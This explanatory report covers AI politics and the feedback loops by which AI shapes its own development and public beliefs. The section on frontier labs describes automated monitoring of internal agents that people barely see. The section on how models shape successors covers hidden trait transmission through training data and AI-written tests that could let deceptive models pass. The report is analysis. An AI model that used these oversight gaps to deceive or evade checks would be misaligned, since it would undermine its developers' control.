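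Most of the binding rules written specifically for frontier developers therefore still come from the states. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's weakened RAISE Act will add similar duties in January 2027. At the federal level, technology executives voluntarily promised Trump shortly before the midterms that they would adopt safety policies. According to Truthout, Trump called the promise "morally binding", but it contained no explicit means of enforcement.

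Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but that doesn't assure stricter national rules. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to advance, and the president can veto them. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, cited the 60-vote requirement as a reason for groups that want regulation to seek a broad coalition.

His own group's main goal, overriding state laws, also requires an act of Congress. If each side can block the other, the industry avoids strict federal rules but faces a growing number of state ones, so Leading the Future gets about half of what it wanted. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues and found that the side with more resources had little overall advantage, while defenders of existing policy had a large one. Existing AI policy differs from state to state,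 so spending that blocks bills in Congress could preserve California's law as easily as it prevents new federal duties for companies.

### Economic dependence

The AI industry could also influence governments without political spending or lobbying. If growth, jobs and pensions come to depend on AI investment, politicians will have a reason to avoid rules that might interrupt it.

So far the US economy's dependence on the AI boom seems real but modest. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US gross domestic product by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that is about $90 billion and $180 billion. These gains are small compared with the boom itself because most of the money goes on imports. If a company spends $100 on a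 server and $70 of that pays for foreign parts, only the remaining $30 adds to American production.

A sudden end to the boom could do more damage than these averages suggest. Shareholders might cut their spending after a crash, and lenders might lose money on half-finished buildings. Some companies have also made spending commitments that only make sense if growth continues. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in such commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Revenue is growing fast, but a rule that halted the growth would also affect the chipmakers, builders and cloud companies that expect to receive the money.

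Anthropic funds campaigns for stricter rules, and its chief executive has called for slower development. But as its spending commitments grow, a slowdown would cost the company and its suppliers more. This would be a reinforcing link even if every executive sincerely wanted regulation.

There is little evidence yet that this link has changed American law. Trump often defends light regulation on economic grounds, but he also cites China and has other reasons to favour the industry. Local voters have been willing to turn investment away. The industry's advertisements in Ohio credited data centres with more than $40 billion of investment and 95,000 jobs, but the state still elected Brown, who had promised to take on what he called the "crypto/data center crowd".

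### What voters want, and how much they care

In the Associated Press and NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. In NBC's election-day exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

It is less certain how many people vote on this basis. Rogelberg reports research from before the summer in which AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters, though its importance had risen more than any other's. In November, 56% of voters in exit polling called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Concern had probably grown in between, after a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks and many local disputes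 over data centres, but the questions were also different. Someone asked directly about AI may well call it important and still rank it below prices, health care and crime.

In a congressional election, voters choose a whole set of policies at once, which helps a well-funded industry. Someone who wants slower AI may still vote for a candidate who disagrees, because of that candidate's position on abortion or taxes. The ballot measures were about data centres alone, and the industry lost almost all of them. But the voters who opposed the industry mainly gave up future jobs and tax revenue. Polls on whether AI is moving too fast don't show how many people would still want to slow it down if that meant losing their own job or part of their pension.

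## AI inside the companies that build it

Voters and legislators influence AI from outside, while the companies that build it decide every day what to train, which results to trust and when to release a model. If AI is changing any institution in ways that affect its own development, the change should appear in these companies first. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic told investors that using each version of its model, Claude, to help build the next makes development ever faster.

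In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design and train its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it had not reached this point.

Building a model involves several kinds of work, and AI may do a lot of one and little of another. Suppose a company wants its next model to make fewer mistakes on long tasks. The work includes choosing an experiment, writing the code for it, and judging whether any improvement is real. It also includes deciding what the new model should value and refuse. If AI took over only the coding, the company would work faster toward goals that people had chosen, but people would no longer make that choice if AI also set the goals.

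### Writing code

Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company did not define a contribution or reveal how much of this code went into use without human changes. For May, Anthropic had said that it could attribute more than 80% of the lines in its production code to Claude. Its leaders were already quoting 90% or more then, but they included scripts and experimental code. Some of the apparent rise may therefore come from a different way of counting.

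Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, handled the other 12% from start to finish, up from 7.5% in April. But AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code.

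The 90% and 88% figures could both be true of the same company. Suppose engineers make 100 changes of 100 lines each. In 88 of them, a person writes 10 lines and AI writes the other 90. In the remaining 12, AI writes everything. AI has written 91% of the lines, although 88% of the changes needed a person.

The amount of code has grown enormously. Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This does not mean that research is 45 times faster, because the other parts of the job still take time. Computer scientists express this limit as Amdahl's law. If coding takes a fraction *f* of the work and becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by

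1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*]

If coding takes up half the time of a job, making it 8 times faster makes the whole job 1.78 times faster. Making it 45 times faster raises that only to 1.96, and even instant coding could not raise it above 2. Anthropic already has this problem because its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

The growth in code may also overstate how much faster coding has become, because some of the code may be longer than necessary or do jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, started from an earlier Anthropic figure of 8 times more code. Assuming that the code's quality had not fallen, he used standard economic models to conclude that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

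### Choosing experiments and judging results

AI does less well when nobody has specified the task in advance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

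OpenAI also asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind recent models, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for the first and largest stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

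Anthropic tested research judgement more directly. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged which choice was better. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

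*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a harder test, in which Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and their colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to work on the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work. The agents proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them after testing them on poor data. When they found faults in reviewing their own work, they mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written both.

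Anthropic's agents did far better on a different research problem, finding ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97%, although their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could try many ideas and see at once which ones worked. The questions from the unpublished papers were more open-ended, so it was harder to tell whether an idea was working. A company can therefore automate many experiments and still depend on a few people to decide which ones are worth running.

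### Why the estimates disagree

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides the broadest measure of AI's role. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic examined Slack messages and other work records and placed the work on a six-level scale. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached the top level, full autonomy, in any of the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI judge AI-generated work.

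The 26% measures who does the work, not how much faster the company works. METR tried to measure the speed between August and October, using Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power for training. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but warned that this share was very uncertain.

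Outsiders cannot follow all of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up might give others a "roadmap" for going faster.

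DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. Its index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference could be chance. DeepMind's latest model at the time, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to investment and computing power. The result is therefore compatible with either no acceleration or a moderate one, and DeepMind may have been using AI less effectively than Anthropic.

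Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the company's faster progress to advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He meant AI that helps develop later AI, not AI that works without people. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he gave no details of the method and also credited investments DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier. He was also talking about newer models, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict. But a company has reason to stress self-improvement when it wants to impress investors, and to be more cautious when it assesses its own risks.

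| Result | What it counts | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% (Anthropic) | Code contributions that Claude wrote | Anthropic did not define a contribution |
| 88% (DeepMind) | Code changes that needed a person | A small human edit may count as much as a large one |
| 46% (OpenAI) | Tasks of two to four hours that agents could finish alone | Researchers chose what to delegate |
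| 26% (Anthropic) | Research and development work that Claude led | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
| About 2 times (METR) | Speed of improvement on well-specified tasks | Most of the key evidence is secret |
| 15% and 2% (Epoch AI) | Share of a human method's gain | It tested two models against one method |

A doubling of speed is good evidence that AI is affecting its own development, but it doesn't show whether the feedback loop will keep accelerating. That depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This means each improvement leads to another roughly 0.1 to 0.2 times as large, a ratio called the loop gain, so an initial improvement would grow by only 11% to 25% in total. METR, which published its findings later, saw no major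 obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* suggests that full self-improvement could be less than a year away if the trend continued. Nobody has yet published a direct measurement of the loop gain.

### Whether the companies still need their staff

AI companies are a good place to test the idea that institutions drift when they need people less. So far they have kept hiring. Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, but its revenue grew far faster than its staff. In April, its own use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, overtook its spending on staff, excluding pay in shares.

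OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer to one question was 40% of their team's headcount. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that many engineers are already less necessary to their colleagues.

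Staff at AI companies still have influence, partly because they know what happens inside and can tell the public. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes how public concern then grew. Within days, several chief executives called for slower development.

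People already see only a tiny part of what the agents do. In August about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. People still set the rules for this monitoring, but they rely on software to show them when an agent breaks one.

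### How a model can shape its successors

A model can influence the next one even if neither people nor the model intend it. The most direct route is training data. Anthropic uses Claude to generate and process some of the data for later models. If Claude tends to agree too readily with users and writes thousands of examples of good answers, the next model may learn that tendency from them.

A model's habits may pass to another model trained on its output, even when nobody can see them in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained another model on the rest. That model then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models. This limits the danger for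 a company that trains each generation from scratch, but not for one that produces several versions from the same base.

AI can also influence its own development by grading newer models during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an older model does the grading and scores confident answers above accurate ones, its successor will learn to sound confident, and may then grade the model after it.

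AI-written tests determine which faults people notice. A model that does not recognise some kind of deception is unlikely to write a good test for it. Its successor could then pass every test and still deceive people in that way. Anthropic also uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits, so the same blind spot could affect both a model's training and the checks on it.

Sometimes one model manages most of another's training. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from fairly vague instructions. Vaguer instructions leave more of the smaller model's behaviour dependent on the larger model's choices.

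The long-run effect of such influence depends on whether each generation of models makes a fault more or less common. Suppose a fault appears in 0.1% of a model's answers. If each generation makes it 1.5 times as common, it will appear in nearly 6% of answers after ten generations. If testing instead makes it a fifth less common each generation, the rate will fall to about 0.01%. Anthropic considers it possible that today's rare faults will compound until people lose control of the models. AI text on the public web could also carry traits between models, including models from different companies.

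### Asking models about the rules for later models

At least one company, Anthropic, asks its current models for feedback on the document that governs their successors, as it explains in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The constitution is a long description of how Claude should think and behave, and Anthropic trains Claude on it. The company does not treat the models' approval as strong evidence that the text is right, because training on the text shaped that approval. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences about later models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences.

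People at Anthropic still decide what goes into the constitution, but models that comment on it can influence the goals of later AI by persuading those people. A model might point out a real contradiction, which people could check for themselves. It might also favour wording that suits the values it already has, and an editor who shares those values might not notice. Such a bias would be easier to find if Anthropic asked models with different training and published both their comments and its replies.

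### Proposals to slow the loop

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for managing the speed of automated AI development. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, counted about 1,337 signatures in his newsletter, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives more than 1,350. The proposal would help governments and companies build the means to slow development later, including ways to check whether competitors had really slowed down, but it would not slow anything by itself.

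If one company stops developing AI alone, this mainly changes who is in the lead, so it matters whether companies can check that others have stopped too. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Rivalry between states makes an agreement to slow down or pause even harder to reach.

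Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. He proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

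The wait would matter more as the loop got faster. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build a model, and each new model cuts the time needed to build the next by 20%. The first two models take 324 days in total, and the tenth takes 24. With a 75-day wait between models, the first two would take 399 days, an increase of less than a quarter, but the tenth would take 99 days including the wait, about four times as long. The wait would limit the company to about five models a year, however good the models became.

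In practice the delay would be shorter, because the company could keep working with its older model during the wait. The company might also avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which made them "much stronger". The wait would be most useful if evaluators used it to look for faults in the new model before it could pass them on.

Evaluators would change what people outside the company know. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much its AI development was accelerating. METR corrected the record after its inspection, but Anthropic could still decide which evidence the public saw. An evaluator would have more effect on the loop if it could report everything to a regulator that could stop a training run.

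David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was accusing a leading company of wanting rules that protect it from competitors, much as Samuel Insull wanted state commissions to protect his electricity monopoly. The accusation fits some parts of the plan better than others. If assessments and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its current annualized revenue on them, while a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 40%. An exemption for small companies, like the one in New York's law, would largely solve this problem. The accusation doesn't fit the wait, which would mostly restrict companies that already had the strongest models and give their competitors time to catch up.

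Representative Ro Khanna has announced a bill that would go further by banning self-improving AI. A complete ban would end the loop instead of slowing it, but legislators would have to decide what counts as self-improvement. If they banned all AI help with building AI, companies would have to stop using the tools that now write most of their code. If they banned only AI that builds AI without human involvement, a company could comply by having an employee approve each step, even if that employee had no time to check it.

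## AI, public beliefs and the text that trains later models

Companies decide how to train a model, but much of what it learns comes from text people have written. Users read the model's answers and may repeat its ideas and phrases in their own writing, which developers then collect to train later models. If distortions grew each time this cycle repeated, AI could change both what people believe and what later models learn. Culture could drift in this way as part of gradual disempowerment.

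The loop could also affect AI's development through politics and money. Chatbots that made people more favourable to AI would weaken support for regulating it, and those that advised people to study AI or invest in it would bring developers more workers and capital.

### How a group could settle on a false belief

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop will lead populations to adopt false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change. In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, each makes a new, imperfect measurement. The AI combines the users' estimates with its own and sends back the result, which the users combine with their own measurements. The users mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told it. A journalist who passes a rumour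 to a colleague and later counts that colleague as a second source makes the same mistake.

Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives each user's estimate, and *λ*₂ the weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's estimate as being as reliable as it claims to be. The AI's confidence influences *N* − 1 users, and each returns a fraction *λ*₁*λ*₂ of it, so the loop gain is (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. If the gain is 1 or less, everybody eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the chance of reaching the truth is zero, because the group recounts its early measurements faster than new ones arrive. These examples have 100 users:

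| Weight the AI gives each user | Weight each user gives the AI | Loop gain | Where the group ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 | The truth |
| 0.11 | 0.1 | 1.1 | A false value |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The truth |

Qiu and colleagues call the condition for false beliefs relatively weak because, with 100 users, the weights need to be only slightly above 0.1. With millions of users, even tiny weights would seem to be enough, unless the AI divides a fixed amount of trust among its users, as in the bottom row. In that case, adding users does not raise the gain. "False" here means only that the group misses the exact value, so a large group could still settle very close to the truth if its early errors mostly cancel out. It would do much worse if the early evidence misled everyone in the same direction.

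A text simulation of the process used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people and an authority that summarised their opinions and reported back to them. The opinions came from a Reddit debating forum and covered four subjects, including whether population decline is good for young people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated people always converged near one end, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In one case, they began in two opposing camps but held almost the same view after 200 rounds.

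Real people would be harder to convert than the simulated ones, who had instructions on how much to trust the authority and no new evidence or rival authority to consult. One model also wrote everyone's replies, so its own tendencies may explain some of the agreement.

### What ChatGPT users talked about

For evidence from real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a year of conversations from a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT. It contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users. They removed 97,809 that looked automated, extracted about 5.4 million concepts, and arranged these in a hierarchy from broad groups to specific concepts. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

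Their measure, lineage diversity, depends on how large a part of the tree one has to include to connect two randomly chosen concepts. For a tree of a million concepts, it works like this:

- If two concepts typically share only the trunk, diversity is 1.
- If they typically belong to the same group of 1,000, diversity is 0.5.
- If they are always identical, diversity is 0.

The researchers could test three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. On the main measure, the trend in users' diversity turned downwards at all three. The abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops", but the researchers tested for a sudden change in the trend's slope. Results for one update were mixed on other measures. Over the whole year, diversity on moral, political and religious subjects fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

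The tables for these three dates give the direction of each change but not its size. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users allows a rough estimate, which suggests that any effect is small. On the main measure, each update was associated with a fall of about 0.12 standard deviations of the variation that the analysis left unexplained, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.07). Two other measures showed statistically significant falls of about 0.14. All six measures fell, though one fell by almost zero.

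Changes in who used the website, and for what, could also explain the results. Qiu and colleagues reply that such changes usually happen gradually, while the trend shifted on particular dates. They also compared the same users over time. But a new version of the model may refuse different requests or be better at different tasks, so the same people could start asking for different things on the day it is released. A student who finds that the new version avoids political questions may use it only for homework, without changing any political opinion. The records for GPT-4 also have a four-month gap.

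Even if conversations did become less diverse, that would not mean people had come to share a false belief. The records show what people asked about, but they can't show that each updated model learned from text influenced by the previous version. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why diversity fell.

### Persuasion on request

Experiments provide much stronger evidence that chatbots can change opinions, at least when someone instructs them to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

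A model's persuasiveness depended more on how developers trained it after its initial training than on its size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart, while ten times as much computing power would add a predicted 1.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI's persuasiveness with that of people, including champion debaters offered cash incentives. AI was more persuasive by 4.6 points. Its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, so it apparently won by making more claims. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later,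 AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, and what remained could be chance.

Chatbots' effects on voting preferences vary. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* describes an experiment in which Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after talking to a chatbot that favoured her, while Harris supporters moved more than two points the other way. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour.

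These experiments show what a campaign could do if people agreed to a long conversation with its chatbot. Paid participants in the 2026 experiments typically talked for 14 minutes, and few voters would spend that long on a political advertisement.

### Influence that nobody requested

According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 89.5% of users' political messages to AI are requests for information or for help with writing or document processing. A chatbot would influence these users mainly through what it includes, leaves out or emphasises.

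Ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events influenced readers' social and political views in a study described in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026). PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* adds that this happened even when the questions were neutral and the answers accurate. Autocomplete can have a similar effect. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports on research in which people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with suggestions from a biased model.

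Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) directly tested whether AI models influence people's views on AI policy in *DeliberationBench*. They asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six models, none of which was instructed to persuade. Half of the topics concerned rules for chatbots, such as whether chatbots should use a person's past conversations. Participants' answers on these topics changed by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, counting changes in either direction. Some of that change is the ordinary inconsistency of people answering the same question twice, but a control group that talked about travel did not show the same pattern of change.

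The six models in this experiment influenced people in very similar ways, so choosing another company's chatbot may provide less variety than one would expect. Even so, participants' opinions became slightly more spread out rather than converging, although the difference from the control group could be due to chance. Opinions also tended to move in the same direction as in earlier citizens' assemblies, where people heard from experts and one another, so some of the influence may simply be learning.

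Other evidence suggests that ordinary chatbot use has little special effect on beliefs. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) describes British trials in which people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned as much as people who used a search engine. The beliefs they formed were no different when the chatbot had been told to flatter or persuade them. Looking up facts may give a chatbot less opportunity to persuade people than arguing about a policy does.

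### Whether models favour AI

Chatbots could help the AI industry even if they never discussed regulation. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest or what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list of subjects to study and in 41% of the investment lists.

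No one knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists, so Trabelsi and colleagues also compared the models' salary predictions with official records. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to a matching AI one, raised the predicted salary by about 10%. In the records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more. The records give standard wages from applications to hire foreign workers, and AI companies may pay more than that. Still, all 11 models overestimated salaries more for AI jobs than for similar non-AI jobs. The study did not test whether anybody followed the models' advice.

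Models also tend to favour text written by AI. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed data in which five models chose product descriptions by GPT-4 between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models showed no detectable extra preference for their own writing or for writing by another model from the same company. The paper's author sells measurements of how AI describes brands, and so has a commercial interest in the question. The result concerns only writing, so a chatbot might still favour its maker's products or political interests.

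If models from different companies all rate AI writing highly, developers who use them to select the best web text for training may keep too much AI writing, whichever company's model produced it.

### AI text on the web

Plenty of AI writing is available to train later models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of web pages available to automated collectors in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

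People are picking up some of AI's habits too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study of 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, which found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", became more common soon after its release. AI can also change the content of people's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar.

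What people publish about AI can in turn affect how later models behave. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on documents that described the same uses of AI but gave users different motives. Copies trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to the user in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. They also sent less money to other people in games than copies trained on documents about helpful users did. Beliefs about users shifted even when such documents made up only 1% of the training text. But the documents were written to agree with one another, whereas text on the web contains many conflicting accounts of AI users.

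### What keeps beliefs varied

Developers can choose what to train on. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the web's most central sites, compared with 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites. A developer that favoured central sites and older text would therefore train on less AI text. The public web may also become less important as companies generate their own training data.

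Better training could also reduce double counting. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models to recognise when several reports came from one observation. The training cut the drift in the models' beliefs after eight repetitions by about 90%. The method requires a record of where each report came from, which most web pages lack.

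Chatbots that adapt to their users may divide opinion instead of making it uniform. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, think both could happen at once: people could use similar language and arguments while their beliefs diverge and harden. They accept that companies have a commercial incentive to build models that produce more varied ideas, especially for research, but expect it to be weaker in areas such as government communications and legal work, where customers prefer safe and consistent wording.

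Users also resist persuasion by AI. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model persuades people less when they think it is politically biased, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning helps people resist. Labelling a message as AI-written does not seem to make it less persuasive. Most Americans think AI development is too fast, even though models' answers favour AI careers. Opinion might be even more negative without chatbots, but any influence they have in AI's favour has not won the public over.

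### Testing the whole loop

Researchers have evidence for each link in the loop, but it comes from different people, models and subjects. To show that the loop has closed, a study would have to follow one change through every link. For example, a company could randomly give two groups of users versions of a chatbot that differed in some harmless preference, such as which of two hobbies they recommended. Months later, it would check whether the groups' own writing differed. It would then train two otherwise identical models, each on one group's writing, and test them on new users.

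If the first chatbot moved opinions by 2 points and its successor moved new users' opinions by 0.2, the loop gain would be 0.1, and the total effect would be only about 11% larger than the first chatbot's alone. The researchers would also have to exclude the first chatbot's answers from the training text, or they would be measuring how models copy one another without people in between.

Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run randomised studies of this kind, though outsiders could use a browser extension that alters what a chatbot shows. Testing the political route would take longer, because researchers would have to trace a change in users' opinions through to a vote or a law, and then to a change in how developers built their next models.
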